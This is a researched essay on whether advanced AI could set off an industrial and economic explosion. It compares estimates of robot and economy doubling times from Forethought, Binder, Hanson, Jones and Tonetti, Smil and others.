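Yudkowsky supported the explosive case with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder for natural selection to find. People have also never been able to use scientific progress to make their brains larger or faster, as an AI could. But natural selection and research laboratories search in very different ways, so steady returns for one don't guarantee them for the other. Researchers now try to estimate the returns for AI software directly, as the quantity r.

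### Why thinking would come before building

In Yudkowsky's explosive scenario, the AI goes directly from software to nanotechnology, with almost no separate stage of industrial growth. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes a slower route through ordinary factories. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, published it as a rough note and expressed limited confidence in its methods.

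Forethought expects AI to automate thinking before physical work, partly because AI research, the thinking that matters most for self-improving AI, covers a fairly narrow range of tasks. Office work also produces documents and meeting notes that AI can learn from, while data on physical tasks is expensive to collect. Physical work involves obstacles, such as jammed conveyors and wet floors, that software doesn't face.

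It also expects the industrial loop to run more slowly once it starts. It estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less, while the efficiency of robots doubles every one to four years. Copying robots is also slower, since a company that perfects a humanoid robot will need years to build its first million.

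The gap between the two loops could still be short. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, since some of those jobs already demand real-time control and a good grasp of how objects move. He notes that workers have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. The hardware for skilled physical work has therefore existed for decades but lacked a cheap and competent operator.

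If Binder is right, the shortage of training data will matter less as AI improves. The difference in copying speed between software and robots will last longer, because building a robot takes metal, motors and a place on an assembly line, however good its controller is.

### From directed workers to nanotechnology

Forethought divides the industrial explosion into stages. In the first, AI directs human physical labour, which is the work still in demand from people once AI does most office work. A worker might carry a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and advise them as they work. The AI could also use the recordings to reorganise a whole factory, or coordinate hundreds of people on a building site.

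Forethought estimates that this would raise physical output about tenfold. It attributes a factor of two to bringing workers closer to the standard of today's best, a factor of three to running firms better, and another factor of two to moving former office workers into manual jobs. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down. These factors probably overlap, since well-run firms are ahead partly because they have better workers. Doubling the number of workers also won't double output unless the number of machines doubles too. Without the extra workers, the gain is sixfold. Either gain would happen only once. A tenfold gain spread over a decade would mean growth of 26 percent a year during that decade.

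In the next stage, robots replace the workers. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, as long as the factories, mines and machines can together make everything needed to build more of themselves. Many early robots might be humanoid, because existing tools and buildings suit human bodies, but later robots could take other forms. Forethought thinks owners may first use robots to make more robots, because nothing else would pay as well.

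In Forethought's account, nanotechnology comes last, as machine builders make smaller and smaller equipment because it reproduces faster. Drexler and Hall hoped to reach nanotechnology directly, through chemistry and small research programmes. Forethought allows that AI might develop nanotechnology early and skip the robot stage, in which case growth would be faster than it estimates for that stage.

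### How fast robots could double

Forethought made two estimates of how long a fully automated industry would take to double. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI to control it.

In 2022 US manufacturers held $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and their value added (the worth of their products minus the cost of the materials and services they bought) was $2.6 trillion. By one estimate, if all that value added took the form of new factories and machines, manufacturers would produce as much capital as they already had in about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6).

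Forethought's text mistakenly uses billions instead of trillions. The *Gross Domestic Product* series for manufacturing in FRED, the US central bank's public database, puts value added at $2.67 trillion in 2022. According to CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* tables, makers of nondurable goods such as food and chemicals alone held $2.8 trillion of fixed assets that year. The error doesn't change the ratio. Forethought's summary table also inverts the division, which would give 0.48 instead of 2.1.

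The simple division omits two things that nearly cancel out. New machines can start producing before the whole stock has doubled, and this compounding shortens the doubling time to ln 2 / 0.48, or about 1.4 years. But machines also wear out, and if owners have to replace 10 percent of the stock each year, the doubling time rises back to 1.8 years.

Forethought then lengthened the estimate a little, because large factories often take more than a year to build. The calculation also leaves out labour, which is very roughly half the total cost, but Forethought expects robots to cost less than people and automated factories to make up the difference by running day and night. Last, it allowed for AI managing the machinery much better than people do, which might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, from two years to between six months and a year. The answer of "roughly 1 year or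 less" therefore depends mostly on this last factor, which is a judgement about software that doesn't exist yet.

The other estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 of work a year, so if it costs $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in about five months.

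But $100,000 covers only a share of the rent on a factory that already exists, and a fast-growing robot population would need new factories. If manufacturers now spread the cost of a factory over ten years, recovering it within one year makes that part of a robot's cost ten times higher. Suppose factories account for a share s of today's price. The robot breaks even after T years, where

240,000 × T = 100,000 × (1 − s + 10s / T).

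T is about 1.3 years if s is 30 percent, and would be two years if factories accounted for the entire price. Building factories in weeks instead of a year or two would also cost far more, and might not be possible. Forethought therefore raised its estimate to between one and two years. It then halved this, assuming that half the cost of a robot today pays for human thinking that AI would supply almost free. The result was again about a year, but Forethought trusted this method less, and its appendix concludes that the initial doubling time is likely to be "a few years".

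The wage in this calculation is also a weak point. An extra worker is worth $40,000 a year to an employer who has a truck or a machine for that worker to use. A hundred million extra robots would each earn much less until there were enough trucks and machines for them to use.

### Binder's check on the whole supply chain

Both of Forethought's estimates leave out parts of the economy that a growing robot industry would need, such as mines and power stations. Binder's calculation includes them by using input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from the others.

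With a single industry the calculation is easy. Suppose that making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 50 cents' worth of them as materials and another 5 cents' worth in wear, and requires a stock of 75 cents' worth. Each dollar of output leaves 45 cents for expansion, so the industry can grow at a rate of 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 percent a year. For many industries, the condition is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

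where x lists the output of each industry, A the inputs they use up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital they need and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the largest g that such an economy can sustain.

In the first part of a series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using 2017 production methods but with robots and computers replacing the workers. The table gives the doubling times in months. Each row adds an assumption to the rows above it.

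| Assumption added | Factories run as they do now | Round-the-clock staffing | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings arrive late | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

By this calculation, a fully automated economy could grow at the symposium's rate of 70 percent a year, doubling every 16 months, with 2017 factory methods and no nanotechnology, if it reinvested most of its output. Using coarser data from other industrial countries, Binder got similar doubling times, from about a year for France to 1.8 years for Germany.

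The cost of robots hardly limits how fast the economy could grow. A $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but the economy would still need about a year to double because factories, power lines and steel mills take much longer to pay for themselves. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work needed ten times as much computing, the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing would rise from 11 months to 18.

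Energy makes a bigger difference. Binder calculates that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and that burning coal on that scale would severely damage the climate. An economy running entirely on solar power with four hours of battery storage would take about 18 months to double, before any allowance for delays or consumption. The table's third row allows much less than this for the switch to solar, so its lower rows look optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply.

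Even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, the present economy couldn't immediately grow at these rates, because too much of its output is things like restaurant meals rather than machine tools. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

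The calculation also doesn't show whether full automation will happen. Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would only postpone the limit. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had been automated could move to the remaining tasks. This assumes that displaced workers can do those tasks and that the number of such tasks doesn't grow as production changes.

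Economic theory supports part of Binder's case. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research alone might not have that effect. An intelligence explosion could therefore leave economic growth roughly unchanged until AI also had machines to run.

### What happens if the doublings get shorter

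A one-year doubling time could get shorter. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern called an experience curve. Forethought estimated from other industries' data that the cost of robots would halve with every one to five doublings in their number. It assumed that each halving of the cost doubles the growth rate.

Suppose the first doubling takes a year, and the doubling time halves after every three doublings.

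| Doublings | Time for each | Years elapsed at the end | Increase in robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 12 months | 3.0 | 8 times |
| 4–6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7–9 | 3 months | 5.3 | 512 times |
| 10–12 | 6.5 weeks | 5.6 | 4,096 times |
| 13–15 | 23 days | 5.8 | 32,768 times |
| 16–18 | 11 days | 5.9 | 262,144 times |

If each doubling took one year, the same 18 doublings would take 18 years. If the doubling time started at one year and halved after every doubling, they would take two years, and if it halved after every five, they would take about nine. The total is also proportional to the initial doubling time, so starting at two years instead of one would raise the 5.9 years to 11.8.

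The pattern can't continue for long, because it would fit infinitely many doublings into the five weeks left before the end of year six. Forethought had the same problem when it extended its curves until robots used 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth, enough for 100 trillion humanoids if each needs as much power as a human body. By then, the doubling time ranged from a few days on its slowest curve to less than a second on its fastest.

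The example also assumes that lower costs mean shorter building times. A manufacturer can halve the price of a robot by using cheaper motors, but the concrete in the next factory will take just as long to set.

It also leaves out everything except the robots. Starting from 100,000 humanoids, 18 doublings would produce 26 billion. At about one kilowatt each, Binder's figure for a working robot, they would draw 26 terawatts, while the whole world now uses about 18. Powering the robots alone with solar panels that average 50 watts per square metre would take about 520,000 square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Spain. Someone would have to own that land and get permission to build on it, and experience curves don't shorten the delays from permits, lawsuits and protests. Forethought left such human obstacles out.

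Ore looks less serious, at least at first. Binder estimates that in an economy five times as large, copper miners would dig ore with about half as much copper as today's and need twice as much equipment per tonne of metal. In an economy ten times as large, they would need more than three times as much equipment per tonne as today. Soon afterwards they would reach copper locked inside ordinary rock, which could take 100 to 1,000 times more energy to extract. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical equipment long before that.

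### Flies, rats and the limits of speed

Forethought used biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their numbers can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks. Forethought concluded that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

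Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but calls the analogy weak evidence on its own because a different comparison can give a different answer. For example, Freitas and Merkle's trend line relating copying time to mass gives about a week for something with the mass of a fruit fly and about 18 years for a 1,000-tonne factory.

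Flies also rely on other organisms to make the sugar and yeast they eat, so a fly population is far less self-sufficient than an independent robot industry would need to be. Algae come closer, since they live on light, water and simple chemicals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But, as Binder points out, they can't generate electricity, hold a large rigid shape or send energy over long distances.

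Nor is biology a true upper limit. Evolution never tried to make flies double as fast as physics allows, and engineers might do better.

Epoch AI would prefer engineering studies of particular technologies, with explicit assumptions about the AI that builds them. The only public example it could think of was Binder's study of solar power, which became the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. The study starts from energy payback time, the time a power system takes to generate the energy used to make it. No economy can grow faster than its power supply can replace itself. The energy payback time is about 1.6 years with today's solar technology and supply chains.

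Binder then designed a power system that could double quickly. Today's panels have glass and framing that let them last 25 years, but in an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last about a year. A system with much thinner panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. When Binder included the factories and the time materials spend in processing, the power system could double in about 16 days. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the doubling time was about a month or less across several designs.

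The design uses perovskite cells, a type of thin solar cell that nobody yet makes at the necessary scale. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would also run out at about 100 terawatts, though seawater holds more iodine and other designs might do without caesium.

Binder's study supports doubling times of weeks better than the comparison with flies and rats does, but only for energy. If everything else were still made with today's methods, free energy would shorten an automated economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half. Robots and chips need long supply chains and complicated machinery, and Binder thought they might limit growth more than energy does. Nobody has published a comparable design for a chip factory that copies itself in weeks.

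### Where robots stand

Factories around the world had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The number rose 9 percent in a year, which would double it in about eight years. In 2025 Forethought put the most recent doubling at six years, so growth has slowed a little. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots, but the total rose by only about 410,000, which suggests that roughly a third of the new robots replaced old ones. Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, grew faster, by 24 percent to almost 250,000.

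Most of the 5 million are arms that repeat a programmed motion. Forethought estimated in 2025 that manufacturers had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids in all, mostly small models for research or for greeting customers. Prices are already lower than Forethought's calculation assumed. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one.

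Cheap robot hardware is useful only if the robots can do the work. In a list of trends that The Robot Report published, the IFR says humanoids meant to fill gaps in the workforce still have to match human dexterity and productivity. They also have to be reliable. A robot that made one attempt a minute and succeeded 96 percent of the time would fail more than twice an hour.

General-purpose language models can now control robots, which supports Binder's argument that physical skill will follow from general ability. Binder reports that they operate robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs, and that systems trained on recordings of people operating machines remotely can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Meanwhile, AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, so for now events are following the order Forethought predicted.

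## The view that the whole economy sets the pace

Some part of the economy is nearly always growing much faster than the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that electric power, cars and computers each did so for decades, yet US income per person has risen by an average of about 2 percent a year since 1870. Several economists conclude that a fast-growing sector eventually runs short of something slower sectors supply. Hanson is one of them, although he also thinks the whole economy might one day double every few weeks.

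### Foragers, farmers and industry

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over the last two million years. Until a few centuries ago most people lived near subsistence, so economic historians can estimate output for that period from population. Hanson found that a few long periods of steady exponential growth, which he called modes, described the record well. He gave rounded figures in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

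| Mode | Doubling time | Doublings so far | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | 9 | – |
| Farming | 900 years | 7 | About 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 10 | About 60 times |

If another change of mode brought a similar speed-up, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. The article gives a week to a month, which is closer to Hanson's projection in his 1998 paper. He estimated there that the industrial mode is still taking over and will eventually double output every 6.3 years, so he projected that its successor would double output every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The symposium's figure of 16 months is longer than all of these estimates.

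The change could also be quick. If the new mode took over as gradually as industry did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of first noticeably departing from trend. It might grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

This forecast rests on two examples, and the data behind the older one are thin. For everything before 10,000 BC, the paper relies on two rough population estimates. When Hanson tested his method by fitting the curves only to data up to 1900, his preferred version predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century. It actually grew 37-fold. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he said that the magazine had worded the forecast a bit too boldly and that his own draft was more modest.

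The paper's claims about what happens within a mode are better supported. Hanson observed that processes that grow faster than the economy almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. Suppose an industry accounts for 0.1 percent of world output and grows by 70 percent a year while everything else grows by 3 percent. In about 14 years it would be as large as the rest of the world economy. Long before then, it would probably run short of customers, skilled workers or electricity. Very rarely, such a process changes the economy so deeply that total growth rises to match it, as happened with farming and industry.

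### Why machine labour would be different

Hanson thought most innovations couldn't change the economy's growth mode because each improves only one part of a large system. Computing power per dollar doubled every couple of years, but someone typing letters on a new computer barely noticed.

A substitute for human time and attention would affect nearly the whole economy at once, since wages make up about two-thirds of all income in rich countries. Hanson pictured the economy's tasks as a landscape. The tasks people do best sit on high ground, and machines are a rising sea. As the water rises, machines take over the tasks it covers, but they also make the remaining tasks more valuable. When factories began to mass-produce cars, designers and machinists earned more, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. If a large share of jobs lies at about the same height, one more small rise would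 let machines take over most of them at once.

Growth would then speed up, even if machines never became cleverer than people. One reason is that a factory can make a machine worker much faster than parents and schools can raise and train a person. Hanson thought this alone could easily double or quadruple the growth rate. The cost of a worker would also fall as quickly as the cost of computing, and a bigger computer industry would make computers improve even faster.

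Hanson expected the first such machines to be emulations, computer models of particular human brains built from detailed scans. AI has advanced mainly in other ways, but the economic argument applies to any machine that can do most jobs cheaply. Hanson concluded that human labour would no longer earn most income, and that wages would fall too low for most people to live on if machines took over every task. The wealth of people who owned land, or businesses that built and supplied the machines, would grow about as fast as the economy.

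### What free manufacturing would add

By the same reasoning, Hanson expected much less from nanofactories. He wrote that even radical nanotechnology would only make the capital used in manufacturing far cheaper, and he put the affected part of the US economy at less than 10 percent. Manufacturing's share of world output is higher, at about 15 percent. Suppose nanofactories made all those goods free. The people and equipment that used to make them could move into the other 85 percent of the economy, and output would rise by a factor of

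1 / (1 − 0.15) = 1.18,

or 18 percent. An economy growing by 70 percent a year adds that much in less than four months. The gain would also happen only once, because a free good can't get any cheaper.

After Hanson posted a recording of his 2010 symposium talk on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a reader objected that he was underestimating nanotechnology. The reader argued that cheap and precise control of matter would transform construction, transport, shops, restaurants and health care as well as manufacturing. If these activities account for 60 percent of spending, making them free would raise output to 2.5 times its original level, since 1 / 0.4 = 2.5. The table repeats the calculation for larger shares.

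| Share of spending that becomes free | Output afterwards | Time to grow that much at 70% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.18 times | 4 months |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 21 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 4.3 years |
| 99.5% | 200 times | 10 years |

On this arithmetic, a decade of growth at the symposium's rate would require almost everything people now buy to become free. Even 60 percent is hard to reach with nanofactories alone, because much of the cost of building, transport and medicine is labour. A nanofactory could make a hospital's scanners and drugs, but someone would still have to wash the patients. The reader assumed that machines would do such work too. In that case, most of the extra growth would come from replacing labour, as Hanson expected.

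The sum leaves out goods that nobody can buy yet. Airlines had no share of spending in 1900, and nobody could have used the price of train tickets to work out what cheap flights would be worth. For the same reason, nanofactories could matter far more than their 15 percent, especially if they made computers that led to better AI.

### Friedman's software economy

The economist David Friedman also spoke at the symposium, and Plus Ultra Tech's *David Friedman* (2011) reproduces much of the talk. Friedman expected the economics of physical goods to become like that of software. Designing a car atom by atom would be very expensive, but each copy would then need only raw materials and a little energy.

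A company that sells a million cars can pay less per car for the design than one that sells 100,000, so each kind of product would tend toward monopoly. Friedman thought the monopolies would be weak, as they often are in software, where companies sell slightly different products and a better one can replace the leader very quickly. Lotus, for example, replaced VisiCalc as the dominant spreadsheet.

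Paying the designers would be harder. In Friedman's example, a company spends $100 million designing a car and sells it for $20,000. A rival buys one, has tiny machines take it apart and record its structure, and sells copies for $500. The first company needs to sell at least 5,000 cars at full price to recover the design cost, and it may not sell that many before the copies appear.

Friedman suggested several remedies, most of them borrowed from publishing and software. Copyright might work better for cars than for music, because a car is harder to hide than a file. Designers could make a car start only when it detected its buyer's DNA in skin cells on the steering wheel, so that a copy would be useless to anyone else. The car could also be free if it played spoken advertisements for local houses and massage services that the driver couldn't turn off. Failing that, rich patrons might pay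 for designs, or volunteers might produce them to build their reputations.

Hall also expected design to be the main delay, so the pace of manufacturing could depend on whether anyone had a reason to pay for new designs.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

If AI did the designing, the company with the best AI might get far ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

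Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are unusually useful for improving one another. It keeps nearly all the improvements to itself and plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, and years ahead of nearly everyone. But the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of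 modern software would have helped the team much. He thought a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements as well as a few big ideas, and that the small improvements usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can get ahead. For example, leaked information and shared standards help rivals catch up, while a design that depends on a few crucial choices makes a big lead more likely. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every other form. The pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages, mainly because information leaked more easily, according to Hanson.

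Yudkowsky accepted the list but added recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. He thought that recursivity and the tendency of early wins to bring later ones explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, did not. A mouse lets a programmer carry out an idea slightly faster, but the programmer still has to think of it. An AI that does research would speed up the thinking too, and might need far less outside help. Hanson replied that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their early wins than teams of people with tools.

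AI that writes much of the code for its successors is already more recursive by Yudkowsky's test than anything Engelbart built, but it is still far from self-sufficient.

In an exchange on Overcoming Bias, the two also disagreed about how self-sufficient a nanotechnology project could be. Yudkowsky argued that automating one step saves little while people still do the others, because the process can't run at full speed until no step needs a person. Designers of nanofactories would therefore have a strong reason to automate everything, though he expected this to take time. Hanson agreed that automation would increase but didn't think self-sufficiency would follow, because automated producers could specialise and ship parts to one another, as companies do now. He wrote that small isolated groups were becoming more capable but were still far less capable than small groups that traded.

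Other participants challenged this answer. One noted that a company such as Google can buy from everyone else while keeping its best inventions to itself, so it gets the benefits of trade without giving up its lead. Another brought up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hanson said that even this project, probably the largest isolated research effort up to that time, took up a fairly small fraction of world output. The participant who had raised it replied that it had employed a large share of the best scientists in the relevant fields.

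That last exchange suggests how one project could get far ahead in research while still producing far less than the rest of the world. Most of the world's best researchers might be copies of a leading AI company's own AI, but the company would still buy its chips and electricity from other companies. How much a shortage of computing power would slow its research is a separate question.

### Weak links

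Growth economists have built similar ideas into formal models, where they call the slow inputs weak links. A standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which was among the most advanced machines ever built but exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had become brittle in the cold. A commenter on Overcoming Bias suggested a simpler example, a factory that copies itself whenever a person pushes a button, so that people are its vitamin part.

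Two inputs are enough to show the effect. Let A stand for everything AI does and B for everything else, and suppose that output is

Y = 2AB / (A + B).

If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If A then grows without limit while B stays the same, output approaches 2 but never reaches it. In the table, A grows by 70 percent a year.

| Year | A | Output | Growth in output that year |
|---|---|---|---|
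| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.26 | 26% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.49 | 18% |
| 3 | 4.9 | 1.66 | 12% |
| 5 | 14 | 1.87 | 5% |
| 10 | 202 | 1.99 | 0.3% |

The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, producers need the inputs in fixed proportions, such as one steering wheel per car. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other. In the example above, σ is 0.5.

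Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so an infinite supply of it would make the economy less than 1 percent larger. They put cognitive work at about a third of the economy, and an infinite supply of it would add about 19 percent (they round this down to 18).

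The second figure is probably too low, because the formula leaves the displaced workers and their equipment idle. If all of them moved to the remaining tasks and did those equally well, the exponent would be 1 / (1 − σ) and output would rise by about 78 percent. Many workers would be less productive in their new jobs, such as accountants who became electricians, so the real gain might lie between the two figures. With σ at zero, the formula that moves workers and equipment to the remaining tasks reduces to the calculation that gave 18 percent for free manufacturing.

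Computers provide some of the best evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If businesses could easily have substituted cheap computing for other inputs, that share should have risen. But for most of this period computers couldn't do the work of a lawyer or a nurse at any price, so the evidence may not apply to machines that can do such work.

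Jones and Tonetti also simulated future growth, using a model in which automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. When they based the model on the past record of US business as a whole, growth reached only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. When they assumed that machines everywhere would improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approached 10 percent by 2040. In May, Jones presented a revised version in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), in which growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

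After that, the outcome depends on whether machines eventually take over the last few tasks. If they do, income in the faster simulation becomes infinite shortly before 2060. That can't literally happen, but it means that nothing in the model limits growth any longer. If people always have to do some essential tasks, growth eventually falls to about the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year.

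The historical estimates behind these simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They calculated from its answers that machines across US business had improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

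Jones warns that, because of weak links, AI could cause harm before it speeds up growth. An economy needs nearly all its links to improve before it can grow much faster, but someone could do enormous damage by using AI to break one link, such as the financial system.

### When machines can replace every input

In the two-input formula, if B also grows by 70 percent a year, output does too. The slow growth in these models therefore comes from assuming that something in B, usually human labour, can't keep up.

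The blogger Peter McCluskey rejects that assumption in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). He expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour by about the end of the decade, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks nearly all of his disagreement with Jones is about when such robots will arrive. Once they arrive, σ hardly matters, because people are no longer the scarce input.

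Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for several decades, including comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten and playing professional sport. McCluskey expects AI to overtake people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. To expand, a robot manufacturer needs electricians but not professional athletes.

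This is a good reason to think that machine production could keep growing quickly even if some human jobs never disappear, but a weaker reason to think the whole economy could. If robots make goods almost free, people may spend most of their money on human services such as care and sport, and measured growth would then depend mostly on how fast those services improved.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) points out other things the model leaves out. Its single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks, where a solution would be worth the most. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI. Coey suggests adding a stock of digital workers that grows with investment, but concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than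 building a model that includes them.

If machines replaced workers, land, ore and energy would still limit growth, as would the time governments and companies need to adapt. These limits allow much faster growth than human labour does. Binder's doubling times of six months to three years cover every industry, so they are an estimate of the pace the whole economy would set if machines did all the work.

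Published estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 percent to 30 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The typical forecast is close to the low end. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, half a percentage point more than the usual medium-term forecast.

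## The view that computing was an exception

Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and materials, thinks computing is a poor guide to how fast other technologies can improve. People who expect manufacturing to speed up often cite computing as proof that a technology can improve by half or more every year, but Smil argued in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that microchips had given people unrealistic hopes for everything else, from hypersonic aeroplanes to 3D-printed hearts.

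Smil calculated how quickly some basic technologies had improved over several decades.

| Technology | Measure | Period | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American corn | Yield | Since 1950 | 2% |
| Steam turbine generators | Efficiency | 20th century | 1.5% |
| Indoor lighting | Light per watt | 1881–2014 | 2.6% |
| New American cars | Distance per gallon | 1973–2014 | 2.5% |
| Steel | Energy used per tonne | 1950–2010 | 1.7% |
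| Travel between continents | Speed | 1900–1958 | 5.6% |
| Travel between continents | Speed | Since 1958 | Almost none |

Most of these rates are between 1.5 and 3 percent a year, which means a doubling every 23 to 47 years. Smil concluded that technologies other than microchips improve about a tenth as fast as Moore's law.

Several of the measures have physical limits, so they may make progress look slower than prices would. A power station can't turn more than 100 percent of its heat into electricity, and an airliner meets much more drag as it nears the speed of sound. Flying has become far cheaper and safer since 1958 without becoming faster.

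### Why a car can't shrink like a chip

The usual explanation for computing's lead is that engineers can keep shrinking the parts that store information. A bit is only a choice between two states, so a memory cell a thousandth as large can hold the same 0 or 1. Many other products would stop being useful if they shrank that much, because a car has to hold people, a meal has to feed someone, and a house needs room for beds. Mark P. Mills, whose articles appear on the Manhattan Institute's *Moore's law* page, has expressed a similar view about energy in articles such as *Energy Tech Won't Progress Like Computing*.

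According to The Technium, a blog about technology, Engelbart told an audience of engineers in 1960 that circuits might get better as they got smaller. Moore was in the audience.

Benson and Magee (2018), in *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making*, compared the cost of delivering music over the internet and by mail on a disc. An hour-long album contains about 2,281 megabits before compression. If a connection costs $5 a month for each megabit per second and runs continuously, a dollar pays for 227 albums, compared with two by mail at 50 cents a stamp. Engineers can keep increasing the number of albums a dollar delivers online with faster equipment and better compression, but the post office still has to carry each envelope.

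Listeners wanted the music and didn't need the disc, so the music industry could escape the physical limits of manufacturing by delivering music digitally. Maps, letters and photographs also went digital, but most of what factories make can't.

Drexler and Phoenix would answer that the tools can shrink even if the products can't. A house built by nanofactories would be as big as any other, but the machines that made its parts would be microscopic and, by the scaling argument, much faster. That would give manufacturing some of the advantage that shrinking gave to chips. The gain would probably come in one big jump, though, rather than over six decades as it did with chips, because a tool that already places single atoms can't get much smaller.

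### How fast other technologies improve

Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has spent years measuring these rates with colleagues. They divide technology into domains, each of which serves one purpose using one scientific principle, so sending music by wire and sending it by post belong to different domains. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) contains the main set of measurements. Performance in each domain grew at a roughly constant rate, ranging from 3.1 percent a year, which doubles performance every 23 years, to 65 percent a year, which doubles it every 17 months.

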